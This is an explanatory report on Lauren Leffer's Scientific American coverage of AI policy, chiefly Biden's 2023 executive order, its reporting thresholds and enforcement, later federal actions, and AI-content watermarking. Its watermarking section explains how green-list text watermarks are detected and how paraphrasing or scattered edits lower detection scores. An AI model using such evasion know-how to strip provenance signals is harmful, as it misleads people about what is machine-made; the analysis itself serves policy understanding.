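# Lauren Leffer's reporting on AI policy, 2023–24: Biden's executive order, Congress and the EU

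## Leffer's policy reporting and what the 2023 executive order required

Lauren Leffer is a science journalist who reported on artificial intelligence for Scientific American in 2023 and 2024. Her main article on AI policy covered Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. In it, Biden directed federal agencies to write standards for AI and the Commerce Department to collect safety information from developers of the largest models. The five academics Leffer quoted broadly favored the order but had reservations. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to the note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

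Leffer had earlier been a breaking news reporter at the technology site Gizmodo, the post that Inverse's *Lauren Leffer*, an undated contributor profile, still gives for her. In a podcast episode on AI training data, Bushwick and Leffer introduced themselves as Scientific American's tech editor and its technology reporting fellow. The magazine's Scientific American author page now describes her as a contributing writer and former fellow. Seven of her articles there deal with law or policy:

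- August 2023: *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*, on watermarks, the hidden machine-readable signals that mark material as AI-made.
- September 2023: *Here’s How to Actually Keep Kids and Teens Safe Online*, on the Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill, and the alternatives to it.
- October 2023: *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models*, on how developers gather text and images from the public internet.
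- Week of October 30, 2023: *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start*, on the order itself.
- January 2024: *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection*, an interview with Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley.
- March 2024: *Banning TikTok Would Do Basically Nothing to Protect Your Data*, on a House bill to ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it.
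- Spring 2024: *Online Age Verification Laws Could Do More Harm Than Good*, an interview with the French computer scientist Olivier Blazy about laws that make adult websites check visitors' ages.

Leffer's pieces on children, TikTok and age checks are about online privacy more than AI. Policy was only part of her beat. Around the time of the order, she also wrote about AI's electricity demand, failing dams and cats that play fetch, according to Scientific American's list of her articles. She covered the order as a science reporter, explaining it to general readers within days of its signing.

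### Whose judgments the articles contain

Leffer based these articles on interviews, and most of the opinions in them belong to the people she quotes. In the TikTok article, Calli Schroeder, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called a ban "a form of security theater". The magazine repeated the phrase under the headline, where a reader could mistake it for Leffer's own view. Leffer gives her own view near the end. After reporting Schroeder's remark that legislators find it easier to go after one foreign-owned company than to pass a privacy law the tech lobby would fight, she writes, without attribution, "Political convenience does not amount to privacy protection, however."

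Leffer's opinions mostly appear in the framing near the top of an article or in its last lines. She calls watermarking "only a first step" in the second paragraph of that piece, before quoting any expert. She ends the training-data article by stating that no significant AI policy or court ruling would make companies rebuild their models, which leaves them no incentive to. She cites no one for this legal claim, so it is worth checking. It is also narrower than it sounds, since a few lines earlier she reports that people in California and the European Union could already ask companies to delete their data, though AI companies were resisting or ignoring the requests. In the two interviews, she writes only the introduction and the questions.

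For her article on the order, Leffer quoted Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory, Gary Marchant of Arizona State, and Daniel Ho and Jennifer King of Stanford. *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start*, a notice from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), presents both Ho and King as affiliated with the institute. Leffer quoted no company, no official speaking for the administration and nobody who thought Biden had gone too far. The article therefore gives a fair picture of what academics sympathetic to regulation thought that week, but it represents the wider debate poorly.

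### Voluntary commitments, executive orders and statutes

Three kinds of rule appear in this reporting, and they differ in whom they bind and in what happens when somebody breaks them.

A *voluntary commitment* binds only the company that makes it. Breaking it carries no legal penalty, though it may damage the company's reputation. An *executive order* is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, whose officials are accountable to the president for following it. It applies to private companies only where an existing law gives the executive branch some power over them, and a later president can revoke it by signing another order. A *statute* is an act of Congress. It can bind companies directly and set penalties for courts or agencies to impose, and it remains in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

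In October 2023 the United States had no general statute on AI safety, although Inside Global Tech's *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy* (2023) counted nearly three dozen congressional hearings on AI that year and more than 30 AI-focused bills. The White House's science and technology office had issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, but it created no enforceable rights. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* lists the blueprint's five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. On January 26, 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help companies find and reduce the risks of their products.

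Both documents bound companies even less than a voluntary commitment does, since no company had promised to follow them. In July 2023, at the White House's prompting, seven US companies signed eight pledges on managing AI risk, including one to develop ways of showing users when content is AI-generated. Leffer accurately described these commitments as voluntary in August. In her article on the order, she noted that earlier steps had set out principles, while "a few key sections" of the new order required action from companies and agencies.

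### What Biden ordered

The order runs to 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The definition of "agency" in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) excludes the independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the critical infrastructure provisions, Biden only encouraged those agencies to help assess risks and consider making their own rules.

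Leffer wrote that "artificial intelligence" in the order meant predictive, perceptive or generative software that can mimic certain human abilities. The order's legal definition, which Biden took from an existing statute, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. It doesn't require the system to mimic human abilities, so a program that scores loan applications qualifies.

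The reporting requirement, in section 4.2, was the main provision that applied directly to AI developers. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. Each company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests.

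Red-teaming is testing by attempted misuse: testers play the adversary and try to make a system fail or do harm. Leffer explained it as the work of benevolent hackers who look for vulnerabilities together with a model's creators. Section 3(d) is broader and counts discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior among the flaws to look for. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies were to report any they had run on a short list of dangers:

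- help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons
- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- the use of software to influence real or virtual events
- a model's ability to copy or spread itself

In the interim, companies had to disclose the results of any relevant tests they had run, but they did not have to run any. Section 4.2 also did not give Commerce the power to delay or forbid a model's release.

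A president needs a law to impose even these requirements on private firms. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Leffer described as a law most closely associated with wartime and recently used to increase supplies of N95 respirators during the COVID pandemic. Section 4.2 therefore states its purpose as ensuring and verifying a continuous supply of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense and for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The choice of law also helps explain why the interim list of tests covers weapons and hacking but not biased hiring software.

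Leffer did not cover a second provision aimed at companies. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for cyberattacks. He relied on a different statute for this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Cloud providers did not have to report anything under this provision until Commerce finished writing the rule.

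Most of the rest was work for officials. Leffer summed it up as task forces, advisory committees, reporting initiatives and guidelines due within a year, spread over eight areas from national security to labor and privacy. The opening part of section 4 bears her out:

| Deadline | Who had to act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2024, then yearly | Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure | Assess how AI could make it more open to failure or attack |
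| March 28, 2024 | Treasury | Publish best practices for banks and other financial institutions on AI-related cybersecurity risks |
| April 27, 2024 | Homeland Security | Work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners |
| April 27, 2024 | Defense and Homeland Security | Complete pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software |
| July 26, 2024 | NIST | Issue guidelines on safe development and on red-teaming |
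| July 26, 2024 | Energy | Plan tools to test whether models can produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats |

Leffer called the planned NIST work "federal standards", but the executive order directed NIST to establish guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". Developers could disregard this guidance.

Leffer did not mention that, once Homeland Security had finished its infrastructure guidelines, the national security adviser and the White House budget director had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making them mandatory, in whole or in part. NIST's voluntary framework could then have become binding on operators of critical infrastructure, but only through further regulation or other government action.

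### Who had to report

Leffer wrote that the reporting requirement applied to models with "tens of billions of parameters", trained on far-ranging data, that could endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly indicates its size. Her description fairly summarizes section 3(k), which defines a dual-use foundation model. The full definition also requires that the model be useful in a wide range of contexts, and that it either perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or be easy to modify so that it does. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards against misuse.

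Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for who had to report, which section 3(k) had left open. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

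Operations measure the computing work that goes into training, which depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens of text. It comes to about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the general threshold. To reach 10^26 at that size, its developer would need some 240 trillion tokens. Such a model has its "tens of billions of parameters", and on Leffer's account its maker would have had to report if it was dangerous enough. Under the interim thresholds its maker did not.

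The requirement therefore applied to far fewer companies than her description suggests, essentially those able to pay for the largest training runs. Her example, the *next* version of OpenAI's GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, which she expected the rule to cover, fits the threshold better than her definition does.

The error is reversed for biology. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens of genetic sequence, would exceed 10^23 operations but fall short of "tens of billions" of parameters, and its training data would hardly count as broad. Read strictly, section 3(k) would exclude many of the specialized models that the lower threshold seems meant to cover. The words "any model" in section 4.2(b) suggest that the amount of computing alone was enough, and without that reading the biological threshold would lose most of its use. The drafting is still loose, because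 section 4.2(a) covers training that a company is only planning, while the thresholds apply to a model that "was trained".

Leffer's summary also differs from the order on timing. She wrote that developers had to share information before publicly releasing a new model or an updated version. Section 4.2(a) requires them to report "on an ongoing basis", beginning with planned training, and does not mention release. The order therefore required a report from a company that trained a very large model and kept it for internal use, while her summary implies that no report was needed.

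Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power, even if they built no models. The interim definition covered a group of machines in one data center, joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so they would take longer. Commerce could replace any of these figures, and Biden instructed it to keep them up to date.

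## The order's enforcement gaps and what became of them

Leffer wrote that every expert she consulted considered the order a meaningful step forward. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, said it was "kind of what we were hoping for". She valued it mainly because officials would gather the information needed to write sound regulation. Daniel Ho, a professor of law and political science, called it "a very important advance". Jennifer King, who works on privacy and data policy, didn't expect it to change people's everyday experience of AI yet. Leffer quotes no overall verdict from the law professors Ifeoma Ajunwa and Gary Marchant, so the reader has only her summary for theirs. She reports reservations from all five experts except Marchant.

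The reservations about the order all concern enforcement in some sense, but they involve different problems. Ajunwa thought the order imposed too few duties to find and correct biased software. Ho doubted that agencies had the staff to carry out the duties it did impose. Hiring more engineers would have eased that concern but not Ajunwa's. King pointed out that the order did not cover military use or surveillance, and Rudin that it did not cover biometric data. Leffer herself wrote, without attributing the point to a source, that executive orders "can be easily reversed".

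### Duties on companies

Leffer called the reporting requirement a first, though limited, step toward mandated transparency, but she did not ask what would happen if a company reported that its model was dangerous. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, put that question to several specialists for Time. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, said the answer was "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the model's release or even order its deletion, because officials had recently used the Defense Production Act to make companies produce things against their will. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, considered compulsory disclosure alone a "very aggressive" use of that law and thought action against a developer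 would have an even weaker legal basis.

The Commerce Department started collecting information on January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as building or planning very large models. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Developers and owners of large computing clusters would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. The department's reasons fit Toner's reading better than Hammond's. Officials wanted the information to decide whether to stimulate the development of certain models, invest in the defense industry or add safeguards against theft and misuse, and they did not list stopping a release among their reasons.

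Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule before Trump revoked the order three months later. Some companies therefore had to report at least once, but the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

The government answered Ajunwa's complaint more fully, but only for its own software. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to check for unequal treatment in any AI they used that affected people's rights, and to reduce any discrimination they found. An agency that could not meet the memorandum's minimum practices for a system by December 1, 2024, had to stop using that system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. In Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice considered the draft version of these practices fairly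 robust.

Biden placed no comparable duty on private landlords and employers. He mostly ordered advice for them, such as the Labor Department's guidance to federal contractors on avoiding discrimination in hiring, which Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) lists among the first year's results. In April 2025 the budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. The new memorandum dropped the specific instruction to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, which had given federal agencies a clear duty on bias for about a year.

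Marchant expected the order to affect private companies in another way, through government purchasing. The federal government buys a lot of AI, he reasoned, and will keep doing so. The order leads it to set standards for the AI it uses. He expected those standards to have a "trickle-down effect", in which whatever the government requires as a customer is "going to be implemented across the board in many cases". This argument depends on an unstated assumption that vendors would rather sell everyone the same product than build a special version for the government.

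That premise is plausible for features built into a product, such as security controls, but much less plausible for duties that fall on the user. For example, when an agency studies how its software treats applicants for benefits, the copy a private insurer uses does not change.

Later events suggest that federal purchasing gives the government leverage that each administration can use for its own ends. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality, with the stated aim of preventing "woke AI". In February 2026 the Defense Department began a legal and political fight with Anthropic, which had tried to negotiate the terms for supplying AI for classified systems. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI signed its own contract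 for this work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. If Marchant is right about how standards spread, these would spread too, but neither case shows whether companies changed what they sold to private customers.

### Staff and deadlines

Ho pointed out that fewer than 1 percent of new PhDs in AI take government jobs, a figure that evidently comes from the 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey. Agencies had also verifiably carried out less than half of what earlier AI orders required. If they lacked the expertise for the new tasks and had already fallen behind on shorter lists, they would probably struggle with this longer one. Ho concluded that it "may be difficult" to implement the requirements "consistently and expeditiously".

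The second fact comes from Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), a study of two orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers checked each requirement and searched more than 200 agencies for evidence, and they described the findings as "sobering", according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The study also weakens the contrast Leffer drew between earlier statements of principle and an order that demanded action. The contrast largely holds for companies, but the Trump orders had also given agencies specific tasks, which is how Ho could count the tasks they had left undone.

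Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists gave Henshall a rival explanation for the poor record. He said Trump's 2019 order had lacked support from senior officials, and that only the Department of Health and Human Services had implemented AI policy in line with it. The president's and vice president's offices backed Biden's order, so by Kaushik's account agencies could do much better this time with the same staff.

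Agencies did do better. Ho and his colleagues split the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence, beyond the White House's fact sheet, that agencies had completed each one. They published their first results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked only management and personnel duties in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

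| Source | Duties examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, at 90 days | 21 that the White House called complete | 11 complete, 8 in progress, 2 without conclusive evidence |
| Stanford HAI, at 180 days | 69 that the White House called complete | 49 complete |
| GAO, September 2024 | 13 due by March 2024 | All 13 complete |
| White House official quoted by Axios, at one year | The latest group of deadlines | All met |

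The Stanford figures are a minimum, because agencies may have met some requirements without leaving evidence that outsiders can verify. Homeland Security, for instance, withheld details of its risk assessments for critical infrastructure, and the researchers accepted that publishing them might endanger security. They were less sympathetic to the Transportation Department, because the fact sheet was the only evidence they could find that it had set up a required working group.

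Even on this strict count, the agencies' rate rose from 52 percent at 90 days to 71 percent at 180, compared with the "less than half" Ho had found for the earlier orders. The comparison isn't exact, because the new percentages cover only duties that the White House said were finished. Still, evidence from Ho's own team showed that his worry about lateness was too pessimistic.

The worry about staff proved more accurate. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, examined agencies' duties to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan to comply with M-24-10. By the deadline, 22 of the 35 largest agencies had published either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the memorandum. Eight more did so within weeks, bringing the total to 86 percent. By comparison, 12 percent of agencies had published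 the plans required under the 2019 order.

The agencies had done this largely with existing staff. Of the 80 publicly named chief AI officers, 89 percent held another main post, such as chief information officer, and only one agency had appointed someone from outside government. Two-thirds of the 42 agencies with compliance plans reported barriers to using AI responsibly, most commonly a lack of money, expertise or technical infrastructure. Only 14 of the 42 described safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards worked. Ho had asked for consistency as well as speed, and testing a system for bias takes much more expertise than publishing a plan on time.

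### Uses the order left out

King was concerned about military use and surveillance, and Biden explicitly exempted AI in national security systems from much of the order. Patel wrote in Just Security that nobody could tell exactly which systems the exemption covered. An official had pointed to a statutory list that includes intelligence work, military command and weapons, but other laws could add to it. Also in Just Security, Bishop Garrison of George Mason University's law school objected to the timing. He thought the rules for security agencies should have appeared with the civilian ones or before them.

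Biden had in fact ordered a separate memorandum on the subject, which he signed on October 24, 2024, almost a year later. The framework published with it prohibited certain uses of AI, such as removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for other high-impact uses. This addressed much of King's concern, though the security agencies would mostly police themselves and their AI officers could waive some requirements. The memorandum was also no more permanent than the order, and on his first day back in office Trump told his national security adviser to review every such memorandum from the Biden years.

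Civilian surveillance received less attention. At The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, Keegan noted that police and intelligence agencies had bought location records from commercial brokers without seeking a warrant. Biden told agencies to evaluate how they collected and used personal data from such brokers, but an evaluation did not stop the purchases.

Rudin said the order contained nothing specifically protecting the privacy of biometric data such as facial scans and voice clones. She was right about privacy, though the order does mention biometric data in a passage on discrimination. Section 7.3 encourages but does not require the federal Access Board, which sets accessibility standards, to advise on the unequal treatment that people with disabilities may face when software analyzes their gaze, gait or hand movements. The privacy part of the White House fact sheet, which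 Keegan and his colleagues annotated line by line, lists research on privacy-preserving techniques and guidance for agencies but has no item on faces or voices.

### The objection Leffer did not report

The academics who voiced reservations to Leffer wanted the government to do more, but NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, thought Biden had already done too much. It described the order as a wish list of red tape and argued that many existing laws already apply to AI, so officials should first find out how far those laws reach. It said more rules would add cost and complexity, which established companies can absorb more easily than new competitors, and would expand federal power over a young industry. The US Chamber of Commerce was friendlier, but it feared that the short, overlapping deadlines, which Ho worried agencies would miss, would leave too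 little time for consultation, and it was concerned about what agencies would produce if they met them.

The argument about small companies was weak against the reporting requirement. When Biden signed the order, no existing model had used enough computing power in training to reach the general threshold, as Henshall reported, so a start-up with modest means had nothing to file. The argument was stronger as a warning about where the order might lead. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, a company that had filed once and no longer met the criteria would have had to submit seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Kaushik, otherwise optimistic about the order, also saw a perverse incentive for developers to keep their training runs just under the threshold, particularly if reporting put trade secrets at risk.

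Leffer's omission was common that week. Henshall spoke to a practicing lawyer and people at think tanks, and so reported doubts about the order's legal basis that Leffer's academics did not raise. The five contributors to Just Security came mostly from human rights, civil liberties and technology policy. Only Garrison worried that the order might do too much, warning that chief AI officers might add another layer of bureaucracy and start territorial disputes with existing offices. Keegan and his colleagues quoted no outside commentators on the order and instead paired the White House's promises with harms that journalists had already documented, such as a crime-prediction program whose forecasts for a New Jersey police department matched reported crimes less than 1 percent of the time.

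None of the three articles gave much space to the general case against regulation, but Leffer's drew on the narrowest range of experts, and her readers had less warning of the argument Trump would campaign on. He promised to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress.

### Revocation and federal control in 2026

Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed the order. Leffer's warning about reversal was correct.

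Some of what agencies had done survived the revocation. Guidance they had published remained available, and the April 2025 memorandum kept the chief AI officers. Agencies also had duties from other sources, including statutes and Trump's first-term orders. GAO (2025) listed the federal government's AI requirements as of that July in a 27-page appendix. The revocation did the most damage to the part of Biden's order aimed at companies, because the proposed reporting rule depended on his instruction.

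For more than a year the federal government asked little of the developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On June 2 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release, Cameron reported for Leffer's former magazine in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Officials had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a channel for early access. Participation was voluntary, and the order did not define "covered frontier models", according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). One clause stated that nothing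 in the section authorized mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but in practice everyone lost access. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The same day, Anthropic said Commerce had cleared Mythos 5 for a limited set of organizations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, and a week later the administration let OpenAI go ahead with a general launch.

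Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. The government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it, which are the powers of a licensing authority. Companies could in theory decline to take part, but Conner thinks they cannot treat the administration's requests as optional after seeing Commerce force a competitor's products off the market. His organization often criticizes Trump, but the view is not confined to one political side. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from Hammond's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

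The text of the June order supports a milder reading. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described it as a victory for those who want AI developed as fast as possible, but it was written before the export controls. Conner also acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. His inference about OpenAI is harder to prove because the company could have agreed to a limited launch for its own reasons, though it said publicly that the government had asked for one.

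The events of June show that the government can keep a model from the public, despite the order's disclaimers. "Licensing" may even imply too orderly a process, since an applicant for a license can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal, whereas Axios' *AI+ Government* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Trump's order improves on Biden's in one respect. Biden's order used computing power to decide who had to report, which Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. Trump's order provides for testing models directly for dangerous abilities, which *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes as a sturdier foundation for reviewing models.

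Outsiders cannot judge how well the administration's AI framework works because the administration did not publish it. The framework was finished in early August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

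## Whether AI-generated content can be labelled as the rules require

Besides the shortage of staff, Daniel Ho worried that Biden's order reflected a "considerable mismatch between what policymakers expect and what is technically feasible", as he put it in Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say*. His main example was watermarking. The order gave the Commerce Department eight months to identify best practices for labeling AI-generated content, but Leffer wrote that no established, robust method existed. However, the order did not require companies or government agencies to use watermarks, according to *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication* from TRAILS, a research institute at the University of Maryland.

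### Detectors, watermarks and signed metadata

Leffer had examined the technical problem in her August 2023 article on watermarking for Scientific American. She began with detectors, programs that check a finished text for signs of machine writing without help from the company whose model wrote it. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) assessed 12 publicly available detectors. By Leffer's account, even the best were less than 80 percent accurate at identifying AI text under the most generous assumptions, and many were about as accurate as a coin flip. All of them often flagged human writing as AI-generated and did much worse once a person had lightly edited the AI text. OpenAI had recently withdrawn its own detector because it was so inaccurate.

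Those figures are for the tools of 2023 and are weak evidence of how accurate current ones are. But detectors still infer authorship from style, so a person whose writing resembles AI output risks a false accusation.

A watermark, by contrast, is a signal the developer adds while the model is generating the content. The software slightly changes the color of small clusters of pixels in an image, or the sound wave in audio. Hany Farid told Leffer that text is the hardest to watermark because it holds the least data in which to hide a signal.

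Provenance metadata is a label attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose adopters include Microsoft and Adobe. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a small, cryptographically signed note in the file's metadata. This is more precise than Leffer's description of it as partly a ledger that keeps tabs on every piece of AI-generated content, which suggests a central register. The signature reveals any change to the note, but it can't stop someone from removing the note by taking a screenshot. As Leffer noted, the standard is particularly useful for authentic material, since a camera can sign a photograph when someone takes it.

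Florian Kerschbaum, a data security specialist at the University of Waterloo, told Leffer that watermarking faces several obstacles. A watermark has to survive both ordinary editing and deliberate attack without spoiling the content. People need access to the detector, but an attacker who can query it freely may work out how to defeat the watermark. Ideally, all the big companies would share one protocol so that nobody could use one company's tool to erase another's signature. Farid also raised the problem of open models, which anyone can download and modify. He suggested putting the watermark in their training data, but conceded that it was "sort of too late" because unmarked models were already available.

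### How a text watermark works

Leffer described a method that randomly sorts a model's vocabulary into two groups and makes the model slightly favor one of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which calls the favored group the "green list". Leffer left out that the software draws a new split for every word, using the preceding word as the seed, as *WaterJudge* (2024) explains. With a single fixed split, anyone could discover the favored words by counting which ones the model overused.

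The detector recreates each split and counts how many words came from the favored half. It doesn't need the model itself, only the rule for making the splits and the model's way of dividing text into tokens. If the text has *T* words and *g* of them come from the favored half, the test score is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

The numerator is the surplus over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In an unmarked text of 200 words, about 100 should come from the favored half. If the detector counts 140, then z = (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7, a score that would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts.

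Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss a threshold of z = 4, which about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would pass by chance. Our 200-word text would need at least 129 favored words to reach it. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the formula is an approximation, so the true rate of false alarms is somewhat higher. The test is still far more reliable than the detectors Weber-Wulff tried, provided the model had a watermark.

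Paraphrasing lowers the score because the new words fall into the favored half only by chance. Suppose someone rewrites 100 of the 200 words as one continuous passage. The untouched words still include about 70 favored ones, but the rewritten words include only about 50, for a total of 120. Scattered changes lower the score more, since replacing a word also changes the split for the word after it. If the 100 replacements are scattered at random, only about a quarter of the 200 words are both unchanged and preceded by an unchanged word.

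| Text | Favored words expected | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 5.7 |
| 200 words, half rewritten in one passage | 120 | 2.8 |
| 200 words, half replaced at random points | 110 | 1.4 |
| 800 words, half rewritten in one passage | 480 | 5.7 |

As the last row shows, a detector can still find a watermark in edited text if the text is long enough. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same for passages paraphrased by people. The detector caught almost all of the writers once it had about 500 words of each one's work. It needed only about 200 words to catch two of them, and it missed one skilled paraphraser, who had submitted too little text.

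Predictable text is harder to mark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", the next word must be "Mathematica", and a watermark cannot change it without introducing an error. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, tested a different scheme that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. On two basic language models, they could detect passages of 35 tokens even after randomly editing 40 to 50 percent of the tokens. On Alpaca-7B, which is trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, they could detect only about a quarter of the responses, although these were typically around 100 tokens long. They also accepted one false alarm in 100, a much looser standard than z = 4.

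Leffer was therefore right that no robust method existed in 2023, if "robust" means able to survive a determined rewrite. But it was already feasible to identify a long, lightly edited text when the company behind the model cooperated, and her article barely conveys how much easier that case is.

### The Baltimore recording and who should pay

In January 2024 somebody posted a recording in which a high school principal in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to make racist remarks. A union spokesperson said it was AI-generated. Leffer interviewed Farid about it for Scientific American within days. His software classified the audio as AI-generated, and he found signs of splicing at five moments in the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. He concluded that the clip was likely, but not certainly, artificial. Someone could have made the splices by joining short synthetic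 snippets, or by cutting a real conversation to shorten it or protect identities. Farid wanted several experts to analyze the clip and investigators to find out who had recorded and leaked it.

His caution was sensible. In her watermarking article, Leffer had reported that Tesla's lawyers tried to dismiss a real 2016 recording of Elon Musk as a possible deepfake. The union was making the same kind of claim, and the public had no dependable way to tell which claim was true. Farid said that no publicly available detector was reliable enough to use and that only a handful of laboratories could do the work. A fake could be made with a minute or two of someone's voice and a service costing $5 a month.

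Police arrested the school's former athletic director that April. A year later he entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanor charge of disrupting school operations, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail. The case didn't go to trial, so no court had to weigh the kind of forensic evidence Farid had described.

Farid also thought that people harmed by a deepfake should perhaps be able to sue the company whose product made it. He said companies had released these tools with "essentially no guardrails", even though the harm was clearly predictable. He added that liability had helped make cars safer.

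The comparison with cars also shows why it is difficult to hold developers liable. A carmaker pays when its brakes fail, but generally not when a driver runs somebody over on purpose, and faking a colleague's voice is a deliberate act. Voice cloning also has good uses, such as giving speech back to patients who have lost it, and a company facing a lawsuit over every misuse might withdraw the product. Developers of open models cannot supervise their users. American companies might also invoke Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, though it is doubtful that the law covers material a company's own model generates.

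These objections are strong against liability for every misuse, but weaker against a rule that holds companies responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions, which is closer to Farid's complaint. The EU adopted a similar test, backed by fines, for its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems not designed to produce such images if the images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

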